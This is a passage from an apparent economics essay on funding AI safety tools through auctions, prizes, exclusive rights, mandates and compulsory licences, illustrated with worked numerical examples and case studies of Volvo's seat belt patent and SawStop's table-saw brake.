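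When money is costly, the funder should also refuse bids above a cap. Che and colleagues describe the standard solution for a buyer that gives no weight to the firms' profits. The buyer adds *F/f* to each firm's cost, picks the firm with the lowest total, and goes ahead only if that total is below *v*. In this example *F/f* equals the cost, so the cap is 50, the same as the philanthropist's best prize for a single developer. For a government with *λ* = 0.3, the cap is 62.5, again the same as its best prize for a single developer. Adding bidders doesn't change the cap, but it makes the funder less likely to pay that much. With the cap at 62.5, expected welfare is 49.5 with two teams, compared with 31.25 with one.

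The cap also limits the harm if the teams collude. Without it, one team could agree to bid 100 in return for a share of the other's payment.

### An open prize

Suppose the funder instead offers a prize to whichever team delivers a working detector. Both teams must spend their money before they know who will win. If both succeed, one of them gets the prize at random.

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models contests of this kind, including patent races and the bounties that companies pay for finding flaws in their software. Each potential entrant has a hidden cost and enters only if that cost is below a cut-off, which equals the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it at that cost.

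With a prize of 100, the cut-off in the detector example is 66.7. A team with that cost expects its rival to enter two thirds of the time. It gets 100 if the rival stays out and 50 on average if the rival enters, so its expected prize is 66.7, equal to its cost.

| | Chance that the tool gets built | Average spending by developers | Average payment | Net gain, *λ* = 0 | Net gain, *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
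| One developer, prize of 100 | 100% | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Two developers, auction without a cap | 100% | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Two developers, open prize of 100 | 89% | 44.4 | 88.9 | 44.4 | 17.8 |
| Two developers, open prize of 66.7 | 75% | 25 | 50 | 50 | 35 |

With an open prize of 100, society is worse off with two developers than with one. Both teams build the detector 44 percent of the time, which wastes one team's work. Neither builds it 11 percent of the time, because each has a cost above 66.7, which is too high given the chance of losing to the other. The rule that the prize should equal the tool's value when *λ* is zero therefore fails once several developers can compete. Gallini and Scotchmer give the same warning about Kremer's patent buyout, which pays developers the full social value.

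The best open prize at *λ* = 0 is 66.7. It deters teams with costs above 50, which would too often duplicate a lower-cost team's work. The net gain is still well below the auction's, and the gap grows with the number of developers. With ten teams, the net gain is 90.9 from the auction and 48.8 from an open prize of 100.

An exclusive right has the same defect, because both teams may spend money to win it. A full right worth 50 attracts teams with costs up to 40 and gives a net gain of 32. An open prize of 50 attracts the same teams and gives a net gain of 48 at *λ* = 0, or 38.4 at *λ* = 0.3. The gains are equal at *λ* = 0.5, as they were with one developer. Duplicated work is a reason to prefer auctions to both open prizes and exclusive rights, but it doesn't favor either of those two over the other.

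### How many teams to invite

Gersbach and colleagues find that adding entrants to a contest doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. Each extra entrant reduces the others' chance of winning, so a developer needs lower costs for taking part to be worthwhile.

In one example, most potential entrants have costs close to the maximum, and the prize equals that maximum. The chance of success is 31.1 percent with two potential entrants, falls to 29.2 percent with four, and then rises again as more are added. The drop is small, but it means a funder can't assume that inviting more entrants will help.

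Inviting an unlimited number of developers may not guarantee success. If costs run from 25 to 125, the prize is 100 and each entrant has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds never exceeds about 80 percent. With ten potential entrants, it is 48 percent. Success becomes nearly certain only if some entrants have costs close to zero, perhaps because they enjoy the work or want the reputation.

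However, when each entrant is sufficiently unlikely to succeed, inviting more entrants always raises the chance that at least one succeeds. A funder should therefore worry more about crowding when it wants a routine test built than when it wants a new method that most teams will fail to find.

### Racing to finish first

Competition also affects how fast developers work. Suppose one team will deliver the detector in twelve months, and a rival could deliver the same tool in eleven. If each month of use is worth 1, the rival's extra speed adds 1 to the tool's value. But if the first to finish wins a prize of 100, the rival may spend far more than 1 to deliver a month earlier.

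*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that this problem does not depend on a particular kind of research. In the model, each firm chooses how likely it is to make a breakthrough by each date, and greater chances of early success cost more. The first firm to succeed gets a prize, which is worth less the later it comes. At each date, a firm compares the cost of succeeding then with the full value of the prize times the chance that no other firm has succeeded. A planner would subtract from that expected prize the value of what the other firms would have delivered later anyway.

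As a result, each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as it would be under the planner. Breakthroughs come too early, meaning that speeding them up costs more than it is worth. The planner has to give every firm the same research plan, so the comparison leaves out any further savings from using only the best firm.

The model also assumes the winner receives the innovation's full value. Under an exclusive right with linear demand, the winner gets only half of it, which weakens the incentive to race and could make research too slow. A prize smaller than the tool's value has the same effect.

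### Choosing the right developers

Gallini and Scotchmer say a funder has to decide whether a project is worth doing, who should do it and how fast, and how to pay for it without monopoly prices. They call the second decision the delegation problem.

An auction solves the delegation problem when the funder only has to find the cheapest developer. Prizes and exclusive rights may not select that developer, because if there is room for only one firm, nothing ensures that the cheapest one enters.

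Delegation is harder when success is uncertain, because two attempts may then be better than one. Suppose a working detector is worth 100. Team A can spend 10 for a 60 percent chance of building one, and team B can spend 30 for a 50 percent chance. If A tries, B's attempt matters only when A fails and B succeeds. The chance of that is 20 percent, so B's attempt adds 20, which is less than its cost, and B should stay out. If A had only a 20 percent chance, B's attempt would add 40 and be worth making.

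An open prize of 100 leads B to enter either way. When A's chance is 60 percent, B still expects to collect 35, because it sometimes wins a prize that A would otherwise have earned. Whether B should try depends on how good A is, but the amount B receives for winning doesn't change with A's ability.

Neil Gandal and Suzanne Scotchmer studied this problem in 1993. Their solution, as Gallini and Scotchmer report it, is a menu that combines fixed fees with prizes tailored to each firm. The firms' choices reveal their relative efficiency, and the resulting contracts give each selected firm a reason to work at the right speed. A fixed payment alone, even if the firms bid for it, might not make the winner work fast enough.

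Such a menu resembles the cost-sharing menu for a single developer, but it is difficult to design because the right speed for each firm depends on the efficiency of all of them. The funder therefore has to consider every firm when setting the terms for any one.

### Pooling what developers know

Developers may also know different things about a tool's value. One team may have heard from hospitals that want a detector, while another knows how often attackers tamper with models. Gallini and Scotchmer show that prizes, exclusive rights and ordinary auctions all fail to combine this information.

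Suppose the detector is worth 150 if both teams have good news about demand, 60 if only one does, and 10 if neither does. The funder will later measure the detector's value and pay that amount as a prize. Each team thinks the other is equally likely to have good or bad news. Team A can build the detector for 40 but has bad news, so it expects a prize of 35 and doesn't build. Team B has good news and expects 105, but its cost is 110, so it also doesn't build. If they shared what they know, they would see that the detector is worth 60 and that A can build it for 40.

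Each team could try to learn from what the other does, but when a team starts work, its rival can't tell whether it has good news or just low costs. Gallini and Scotchmer also describe a case in which two firms both invest because each wrongly thinks the other has good news.

Scotchmer proposed asking the firms what they know about value before choosing one to do the work. The funder would reward them if their reports agreed and penalise them if they didn't, then choose the cheapest firm. This works if the firms' information tends to match, since a firm that tells the truth is then more likely to agree with an honest rival. However, two firms that always gave the same false answer would also agree. Gallini and Scotchmer doubt that a government could enforce the necessary payments, because some firms might have to pay the government and others might receive money without doing any work.

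### When the tool may be impossible

Sharing information can also discourage developers. If nobody knows whether a reliable detector is possible, each team's failure makes the others more pessimistic.

In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study what a contest should reveal in this situation. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a detector is possible. Two teams have two periods to find it, and each period of work costs a team 9. If the detector is possible, a team that works for one period has a 60 percent chance of finding it. The prize is 100.

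In a public winner-takes-all contest, the funder announces any success immediately. If both teams fail in the first period, each puts the chance that a detector is possible at only 14 percent. Another attempt would earn a team at most 8.3 on average, even if its rival stopped, so both give up.

Now suppose the funder announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally if both teams succeed. A team that fails in the first period doesn't know whether its rival failed too. It puts the chance that a detector is possible at 29 percent and expects to earn 9.9 from another attempt, so it continues. The overall chance of success rises from 42 to 48.7 percent.

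Sharing the prize is essential. If the first winner still took the whole prize, a team would worry that its rival had already won, and its expected earnings from a second attempt would fall to 4.8.

The hidden contest also leads to more duplicated work, because a team may continue after its rival has succeeded. In this example, the additional work costs 12.6 on average and raises the chance of success by 6.7 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the detector is worth more than about 188. This is consistent with what Halac and colleagues find more generally. A funder that counts the teams' costs may still prefer a hidden contest if the innovation is worth more than the largest prize the funder can offer.

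### Paying for research with the next contract

A buyer can reward an inventor partly through the rent from a follow-on maintenance contract. Che and colleagues show how to combine that rent with cash.

If the buyer can see each firm's maintenance cost, it should reward the inventor only with cash and give the job to the cheapest firm. If that cost is hidden, the buyer should start by favouring the inventor when it awards the job. If the inventor and a rival have almost the same maintenance cost, choosing the inventor wastes almost nothing and gives it the profit the rival would have earned, whereas a cash prize would require new money.

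How far the buyer should favour or handicap the inventor depends on the invention's value. In Che and colleagues' numerical example, values and costs run from 0 to 1, and costs are equally likely to be anything in that range. Multiplied by 100, their results are:

| Value of the invention | Highest cost at which the inventor can get the job | Highest cost at which a rival can get it | What the inventor needs to beat the rival |
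|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 10 | a cost at least 26% lower |
| 70 | 46 | 35 | a cost no more than 32% higher |
| 95 | 95 | 47.5 | a cost no more than twice as high |

The inventor also gets cash when the value is 95, but not when it is 20 or 70. In their model, the buyer uses cash only after favoring the inventor as much as possible in awarding the job. At that point the buyer gives the inventor the whole expected surplus, which it could do by paying the invention's full value and letting the inventor either do the work or hire somebody else.

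If several firms invent competing tools, the buyer may favour more than one when awarding the job, but it should never divide the cash between them. Whether it should encourage several firms to try depends on how uncertain the research is. One firm is enough if all would produce similar results, but if results could vary widely, more attempts give the buyer a better chance of an excellent tool.

These rules work only if a court can verify the invention's value. When it can't, Che and colleagues find that the buyer should promise the inventor an advantage in any follow-on contract and then decide whether to go ahead. The inventor earns nothing from a poor tool, because the buyer won't want it maintained. South Korea gives a similar advantage to companies that propose infrastructure projects themselves. When they bid for the work, they get a bonus of 5 percent of the total score, or 10 percent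 if the authority adopts their proposal unchanged.

This way of paying is less useful for a safety test that needs no upkeep, since there is no later job to award. It can also discourage other firms from bidding if bids are expensive to prepare, a cost the model leaves out.

### Three questions for the funder

The best method therefore depends on what the funder knows. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a practical guide for governments, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) ask whether the funder can describe the problem it wants solved, specify what would count as a solution, and identify the developers most likely to succeed.

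| Can describe the problem | Can specify a solution | Can identify the best developers | Methods that make most use of this information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | training and support for a whole field, research tax credits |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | grants for a researcher's own agenda, in-house research |
| Yes | No | No | a prize for the best entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | managed research programmes, joint ventures, research contracts |
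| Yes | Yes | No | prizes for meeting a target, milestone payments, advance market commitments, payments per unit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | procurement contracts, project grants, loans |

The detector belongs in one of the last two rows, because the funder can write a test for it. An auction or a call for proposals may help identify the best team. A contract with that team then avoids duplicated work and the extra reward developers need for the risk of losing a contest. If neither gives reliable information, a prize lets teams use their own knowledge to decide whether to enter.

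Many other safety problems don't fit those rows. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a policymaker can describe but can't say what a verifiably safe system would look like. The funder then can't offer a prize for meeting a target, but it can offer one for the best entry or, if it knows which teams are capable, pay them to explore.

The table is only a starting point. The answers are rarely a clear yes or no, and Clancy and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether following the table leads to better results. They also don't consider whether stronger exclusive rights would work better than public funding.

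Where capable teams can't afford to wait for a prize, Clancy and colleagues suggest milestone payments or loans.

The funder should also ask whether different teams are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose two detectors depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being right, and both will work if it is. Funding both gives a 50 percent chance that at least one works, while funding two independent approaches with the same individual odds gives 75 percent. With an open prize, every entrant could choose the same approach, so Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder in this position select a few different approaches itself.

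## Safety tools whose benefits fall on outsiders

So far, a tool's value has meant what its users would pay for it. But a hospital that runs a tamper detector also protects its patients and any organisation that a hijacked model might attack, none of whom buy or use the detector. The value they receive is the tool's outside benefit, and the hospital has no reason to pay for it.

Suppose 100 organisations that deploy AI systems could use a safety tool. Its value to them is spread evenly from $0 to $1 million. Each deployer that adopts it also spares outsiders an expected $2 million in harm.

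### What a price costs when outsiders benefit

If the tool is free, every deployer adopts it. Deployers gain 50 and outsiders gain 200, for a total of 250. A developer with an exclusive right charges 0.5, as it would if there were no outsiders. Half the deployers buy the tool, and the developer earns 25. The buyers value the tool at 37.5 in total and outsiders gain 100, so the total falls to 137.5.

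Society therefore loses 112.5 to pay the developer 25, or 4.5 for each dollar of reward. Without the outside benefit, the loss would be 12.5, or 0.5 per dollar. A prize of the same size wastes less if the cost of funds, *λ*, is below 4.5.

If the keenest deployer values the tool at *a* and each adoption is worth *e* to outsiders, the loss per dollar is

*D/π = 1/2 + 2e/a*.

Even an outside benefit of a quarter of *a* doubles the loss per dollar. Some of the gentler ways of charging that looked attractive earlier also do badly when outsiders benefit.

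| | Deployers that adopt | Total value | Developer's revenue | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 100 | 250 | 0 | none |
| One price of 0.5 | 50 | 137.5 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 for the keener half, 0.25 for the rest | 75 | 196.9 | 31.25 | 1.7 |
| Price capped at 0.1 | 90 | 229.5 | 9 | 2.3 |

Outsiders lose 2 whenever a deployer goes without the tool, however little that deployer valued it, so even the smallest price causes a social loss of about 2 for each dollar it raises. At *λ* = 0.3, the best price is therefore zero. When only users mattered, charging two prices cut the loss to 0.1 per dollar, and a low capped price did almost no harm. In the earlier example, a small charge plus a cash top-up did better than a prize alone.

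All this depends on the price being too high for some deployers. If every deployer valued the tool at between 0.8 and 1, the developer would charge 0.8, sell to all of them and so protect every outsider. A developer that could charge each deployer exactly what the tool is worth to it would also sell to all of them.

### Profit as a guide to value

The income from an exclusive right is also a poor guide to which tools are worth building. Suppose a convenience tool is worth between 0 and 4 to each deployer and nothing to outsiders. If both tools were free to use, the safety tool would be worth 250 and the convenience tool 200. Under exclusive rights, the safety tool earns 25 and the convenience tool earns 100. If each costs 20 to build, both are profitable, but a developer with time for only one will build the convenience tool. If the safety tool costs 40, no developer will build it in return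 for an exclusive right, although it is worth more than six times its cost.

Schemes that estimate value from market data have the same weakness. In Kremer's patent buyout, a markup of 2 on the exclusive right's private value pays the full 200 for the convenience tool but only 50 for the safety tool, which would need a markup of 10. The same markup works for every tool only if outside benefit makes up the same share of each tool's value.

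Paying for each adoption, on the other hand, works better than it did before, because most of the tool's value no longer depends on what each user would have paid. Here, a payment of 2 per adoption gives the developer 200, or 80 percent of the tool's value, even if the funder knows nothing about demand. The funder does need to know how much harm each adoption prevents, which it can't learn from any market.

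Many of the outsiders may live abroad. A country with a fifth of the deployers and a fifth of the outsiders gains 50 from free release. At *λ* = 0.3, it would by itself pay up to about 38 for the tool. That country can fund the tool for the whole world if it costs 30, but if it costs 60, several countries have to share the cost. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might contribute to AI safety as a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for those that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They warn, though, that uncoordinated action could also intensify a race between these powers.

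### Tools that users would refuse for free

Some safety tools make a product worse for the company that sells it. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot will also block some harmless ones and may slow every answer. The company may refuse such a tool even if it is free, especially if its rivals don't use one.

Suppose the filter costs each deployer between 0 and 1 in lost business, with an average of 0.5, and each deployer's use of it still prevents 2 in harm to outsiders. If all 100 deployers used it, society would gain 200 − 50 = 150. But no deployer will use it by choice, so an exclusive right to it is worthless, and a prize for inventing it pays for a tool that goes unused. The funder has to change the deployers' incentives as well as the developer's.

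The funder could pay deployers to adopt the filter. It would then face the same problem as with a developer's hidden cost, because it doesn't know how much business each deployer would lose. A payment of 0.5 attracts half of them and yields 80 after the cost of funds at *λ* = 0.3. A payment of 1 attracts all of them and yields 120, although deployers keep half of the payments as information rent. The funder also has to check that deployers keep the filter on.

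Liability makes deployers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose each deployer has a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 200, and the filter removes that risk. A deployer that would have to pay the full 200 saves 2 on average by installing the filter, so it does. But a deployer with assets of only 40 can't pay more than that, so the filter saves it only 0.4 on average. Sixty of the 100 deployers would then go without the filter.

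Compulsory insurance could close this gap. A deployer required to insure for 200 would pay a premium of about 2 without the filter and almost nothing with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm in practice. Insurers can require precautions as a condition of cover, and some have paid for safety research and shared the results. But insurance also makes policyholders less careful, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers.

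For AI, Trout recommends a narrow mandate covering catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it insures. Such an insurer would gain from any tool that reduced claims across the industry, so it might pay for one and give it to every policyholder. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in this conclusion. The insurer would also need to be able to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

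The simplest remedy is to mandate by law that every deployer use the filter. This achieves the full 150 if the filter is free, and the funder doesn't have to pay for adoption. However, a mandate treats all deployers alike. If a few would lose more than 2 from using the filter, a mandate would make them adopt it anyway, whereas full liability would let them pay for the harm instead.

### How a mandate raises the price

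A mandate combined with an exclusive right gives the developer much more power over price. Suppose each deployer would lose 3 by leaving the market. Before the mandate, it would pay nothing for the filter. Afterwards, it would pay up to 3 minus the value of the business it loses by using the filter, which comes to between 2 and 3. The developer charges 2, sells to all 100 deployers and earns 200 from a right that was worthless before the mandate, even if the filter cost only 30 to develop.

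If everyone can afford to comply, this is only a transfer. But suppose 20 of the 100 deployers are small, with products worth 1.5 to them. The developer still charges 2, because it earns 160 from the other 80 and could sell to all 100 only by charging 0.5. The small deployers close down products they could have run safely at a profit, and their customers lose the service.

Under a compulsory licence, the government lets anyone use the invention for a fee that it sets. A fee of 0.3 per deployer would raise 30, enough to cover the development cost, and even the small deployers could afford it. If a mandate requires deployers to use the filter, they can't avoid the fee by going without it, so the fee does little of the harm that prices usually do by discouraging use. The fee also makes the companies that create the risk pay for the filter's development, instead of taxpayers.

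The government still has to choose the fee without knowing the development cost. It should also commit to the fee before anyone starts work, to prevent the hold-up described earlier.

A buyout achieves free release, but it too depends on timing. The filter is worth nothing to its owner if nobody expects a mandate, and 200 once the law is in force. If there is a 50 percent chance of a mandate, the owner can demand about 100. A funder that expects to want a mandate should therefore agree on the payment first, through either a buyout or a prize that requires free release.

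A law can also limit the price by requiring a result rather than a specific method. Deployers could then use any filter that blocks enough dangerous requests, and the developer couldn't charge them more than it would cost to build or buy another one. This helps only if there is another method that the developer's rights don't cover.

The histories of two safety devices show how much this can matter. Both devices mainly protect their users, so their histories are better evidence about mandates and exclusive rights than about benefits to outsiders.

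### Volvo's seat belt

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish car maker Volvo, designed a seat belt with one strap across the chest and another across the hips. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* reports that he spent about a year on it. Volvo introduced the belt in 1959 and fitted front belts in all its cars by 1963. The American patent dates from July 1962, and Calloway's *Volvo Patented the Three-Point Seat Belt in 1959, Then Opened the Patent* gives its number as 3,043,625. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design for free, under what Berg's *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent* (2022) calls an "open patent".

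Volvo received no prize, but it could recover the cost of a year of engineering work by selling cars. Berg notes that Volvo had used the design for three years before it received the American patent. A developer in this situation needs no special reward.

Volvo's free release of the seat belt design made a later mandate simpler. The United States required the belt on all new vehicles from 1968, according to *Automotive History 101*, an account by the car dealer University Volvo. Manufacturers had to pay for straps and buckles, but not for the design. The law came nine years after the belt, which suggests that a free design was not enough to put the belt in every car.

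Volvo may have given up less than the story implies. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says it was not certain Bohlin would get a patent, because another type of three-point belt already existed. If rivals could have used a similar belt anyway, the patent would have earned little. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the belt with saving at least a million people, but this is the company's own account and doesn't separate the effect of the invention from the effect of giving it away.

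### SawStop's table-saw brake

In 1999, the inventor Stephen Gass developed a table saw that senses contact with skin and stops the blade before it can cut deeply. He showed it to several large manufacturers in 2000, but no major manufacturer adopted it, according to LexPlug's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc. Case Brief*. Gass and his partners, who owned the exclusive right to the technology, sold saws under the name SawStop. In 2003 they petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on all table saws.

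*Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* put the number of table saw amputations at roughly 11 a day. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule, has the most detailed figures. It reports that about 49,000 people needed medical treatment in 2017 after touching a blade. The rule would have limited the depth of a cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second.

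SawStop put the extra cost of its system at about $58 per saw in 2012, but its saws are among the most expensive on the market. When CPSC published its proposal, the cheapest SawStop cost $900, while other bench saws, the smallest and most common type, started at $139. The brake explains only part of that gap, since the cheapest saws also have lighter frames and simpler motors.

CPSC estimated that the rule would cost between $338 and $1,210 per bench saw, and that the brake would prevent about $3,150 in injury costs over the saw's life. It put the net benefit of the whole rule at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. However, 69 percent of the injury costs are for pain and suffering, which CPSC valued using jury awards. If that share also holds for bench saws, counting only medical bills and lost work would reduce the benefit to roughly $980 per saw, within the range of the costs.

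#### The pressure from lawsuits

Liability had already given manufacturers some reason to adopt the brake. Carlos Osorio hurt his hand on a construction site while using a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179 (Judge Torruella, *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*). A jury awarded him $1.5 million, and the appeals court let the verdict stand in 2011, even though he had removed the blade guard (Abnormal Use, *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer*).

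A rough calculation suggests why such verdicts might not be enough. CPSC's low estimate is that the brake would add $193 to the price of a bench saw. At $1.5 million per verdict, a manufacturer would have to lose one case for every 7,800 saws to make the brake worth fitting. At the injury rate CPSC reports, users of that many saws would suffer about 435 injuries over ten years, so leaving the brake out is cheaper if fewer than one injured user in 435 wins that much. This ignores smaller settlements, legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, which strengthen the incentive to fit the brake, and royalties to SawStop, which weaken it.

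#### Patents and licences

One manufacturer, Bosch, did adopt similar protection in a saw called the REAXX. Its $100 cartridge worked twice, and activation didn't destroy the blade. SawStop's $95 cartridge works once, and the user also has to replace the blade. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission (USITC) in 2015. According to the USITC, a judge there found that the REAXX infringed two of the four patents at issue. In January 2017, the commission barred Bosch from importing the saw, so SawStop's exclusive right removed a rival that was probably cheaper to maintain.

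If CPSC had required the brake, other manufacturers would have needed either a licence or a technology of their own. CPSC thought that developing one would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps several million, and that the result might still infringe SawStop's patents. It expected most small manufacturers to seek licences, paying royalties to a competitor, and to leave the market if they couldn't get acceptable terms.

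ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* reports rivals' complaints that SawStop had used the threat of a mandate and of patent suits to demand excessive royalties. One complaint quotes Gass as saying "we've tried to patent everything that we could". The tool maker Stanley Black & Decker asked CPSC to combine any mandate with a commitment to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. CPSC's October 2023 letter to SawStop, *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, noted that more than 100 patents related to the technology had been issued as of 2016 and that no FRAND commitment was on record.

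CPSC couldn't impose one because, as it told commenters, it has no legal authority to license patents or control prices. It also couldn't estimate the royalty, and left it out of the rule's costs because a royalty is a transfer. That reasoning holds for saws that people still buy, but not for sales that the royalty prevents. Even without royalties, CPSC expected sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent.

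By CPSC's figures, the rule would still have been worthwhile with a moderate royalty. At a hypothetical $100 per saw, the patent owner would have collected $32 million to $54 million a year, a small fraction of the estimated net benefit. A buyout costing several hundred million dollars could also have been worthwhile. But CPSC had no power to cap the royalty, so nobody could be sure it would be moderate.

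In February 2024, SawStop offered to give up a patent that opponents had called their main obstacle (Occupational Health & Safety, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule for Table Saws*, 2024). *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) objected that this was one of more than 100 patents and that the offer would take effect only after a mandate. SawStop had also just sued Felder, whose saws retract the blade before it touches the skin, over three other patents. CPSC's staff had counted Felder's system as a possible alternative, although it was available only on saws costing more than $25,000.

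#### The end of the proposed rule

CPSC announced on 20 August 2025 that it would drop the rule, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported. It formally withdrew the rule as of 29 September, and any future rule would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* warned of more amputations.

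In January, under Feldman, by then its acting chairman, CPSC (2026) defended the withdrawal as having prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly". It claimed that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. The proposal allowed any technology that passed the test, and CPSC had argued in 2023 that this would encourage new ones, but SawStop was the only company selling the protection on ordinary saws in the United States. Manufacturers also disputed the costs and whether newer blade guards had already reduced injuries, but the fear of a monopoly gave opponents an argument they couldn't have used against the seat belt.

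### The case for keeping a safety tool exclusive

**Attackers can misuse some safety tools.** An attacker with a copy of the tamper detector could keep adjusting a model until the detector missed the tampering. More generally, Blomquist and colleagues describe how sharing safety advances can also spread risky capabilities. If free release of the first tool in this section let attackers cause harm of 150, the value of free release would fall from 250 to 100, less than the 137.5 from an exclusive right that kept attackers out.

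A patent wouldn't keep a safety tool from people who would misuse it, because patent offices publish how inventions work. The developer would have to keep the method secret, run the tool on its own servers, and turn away paying customers who seemed suspicious. Each refusal loses the developer money unless it is liable for what those customers do.

A funder can award a prize on the condition that only approved users get access to the tool, free of charge. The developer or a public body would run the tool and check applicants. If the checks cost 5 and worked, the tool would be worth 245. Restricting access makes the tool safer, and the funder can do that without charging users. An exclusive right is better only if the developer is much better at spotting attackers than anyone the funder could appoint.

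**Users' payments can fund maintenance and support.** A prize paid on delivery gives the developer no reason to fix the tool a year later, whereas a developer that sells subscriptions has to keep the tool working or its customers will cancel. If the first tool lasts ten years, the exclusive right earns 2.5 a year, and upkeep costs 1 a year, the developer will maintain the tool.

The funder could instead pay 1.5 for each year in which the tool passes a fresh test. At *λ* = 0.3, this wastes 0.45 a year, while the exclusive right costs society 11.25. The funder can pay for support in a similar way, or leave it to the market, since any firm can sell help with a free tool. However, the funder might stop paying if, for example, a government cuts the budget in the fourth year, whereas subscribers would keep paying as long as they found the tool useful. Putting the 15 in escrow at the start would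 protect against that, but the money would then be unavailable if a better tool came along.

The best argument for exclusive rights when value was hidden was that the funder doesn't have to judge merit, and the table saw supports part of it. Gass developed his brake without a funder asking for it, and he took it to market himself after the big manufacturers declined. A prize committee in 1999 might never have thought of a saw that senses skin.

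Sales measure only what buyers want for themselves. If most of a tool's value goes to outsiders, somebody has to estimate that value, whether a funder setting a prize, a court awarding damages or a regulator writing a mandate. The government still had to do this work for SawStop, even though the company had an exclusive right. SawStop's founders asked for a mandate in 2003, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission spent much of the next 22 years studying injuries, costs and patents before it gave up on the mandate.

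A prize can still use demand as a partial test of a tool's value by paying only when deployers choose the tool, as an advance market commitment does. But this doesn't help with tools like the filter, because deployers would refuse even one that worked perfectly.

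## What happened when each was tried

How well a prize works depends on things the funder has to guess, such as how strongly developers respond to money and how many users a price would exclude. Past schemes give some evidence on both. But there seems to be no controlled comparison of prizes and exclusive rights in which only the developer knew the cost. Researchers have mostly studied whether a particular prize led to more inventions, or whether a particular exclusive right held back later work.

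### Would it have happened anyway?

Even those narrower questions are hard to answer, as Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*. The consultancy McKinsey listed about 200 prizes for results specified in advance, and sponsors had awarded all but a handful. That is weak evidence that the prizes worked, because a sponsor may pick a target that companies would soon reach without a prize. The Archon X Prize, for example, offered $10 million for a cheap way to sequence 100 human genomes in ten days, but several firms were already investing in faster sequencing when its sponsor announced it.

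An evaluator has to estimate whether the tool would have appeared without the prize and, if so, how much later and how good it would have been. If a prize of 60 makes a tamper detector worth 10 a year available two years sooner, the prize adds 20 worth of use, even if the detector is worth 100 over its whole life.

Williams describes an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani in which more than 500 programmers spent ten days on a problem from NASA. Groups were randomly assigned to compete for $1,000 or for no money, and the cash nearly doubled performance. The effect was larger for more skilled programmers, who had a better chance of winning. This is good evidence that money increases effort on a short coding task. However, no group worked for an exclusive right. The main cost was also the programmers' own time, and only they knew what it was worth.

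### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The best historical evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its yearly shows. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939 and matched them with British patents. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms and measured how much force it took to pull each plough. If no entry was good enough, the judges awarded no prize. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine, and a year later they awarded it to an improved model from the American maker Cyrus McCormick.

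The society might have offered prizes in fields where invention was already moving fast, so comparing fields with and without prizes could mislead. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated prizes among three groups of machines on a plan fixed in 1855, so Brunt and colleagues trust the evidence from those years most. They estimate that doubling the prize money raised the number of patents in a field by less than 1 percent, while an extra medal raised it by 8 percent and a gold medal by 12 to 16 percent.

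The effects were larger for patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, which suggests that those patents were valuable. An extra medal raised the number of renewed patents by 18 percent and a gold medal by 23 percent, but both estimates became less certain once Brunt and colleagues accounted for prize money offered at the same time. They found no statistically significant effect on patents over the whole century. The gold medal figures are also based on only the 13 gold medals that the society awarded in the years they could study.

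Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered the competitions or patented more than once, and found no sign that prizes made them switch from one type of machine to another. Inventors who never entered also patented more machines of the types with medals, perhaps because they learned from the medals what farmers needed. But some inventors may have delayed work until the competition for their type of machine, and others may have patented machines they would otherwise have left unprotected. Either would make the prizes look more effective than they were. On the other hand, counting patents misses useful machines that nobody patented.

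The tiny effect of money here is weak evidence about how makers would respond to a prize large enough to pay for development. The average cash award was only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, and in 1848 the makers unanimously told the society's stewards that even winners didn't recover their expenses. They entered because a prize was good advertising. Suppose a maker expects to earn £500 from selling its machine and £10 from a prize. Doubling the prize raises its total reward by about 2 percent, so it would be surprising if many more makers responded.

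Quality could be verified, as the standard model assumes, but winners could keep their patents and charge for their machines. The prize therefore supplemented an exclusive right, and probably worked partly by making that right more valuable. A medal could not increase sales for a developer that had to release its detector free, though it might help the developer win consulting work or attract staff. The society collected sale prices but never learned development costs.

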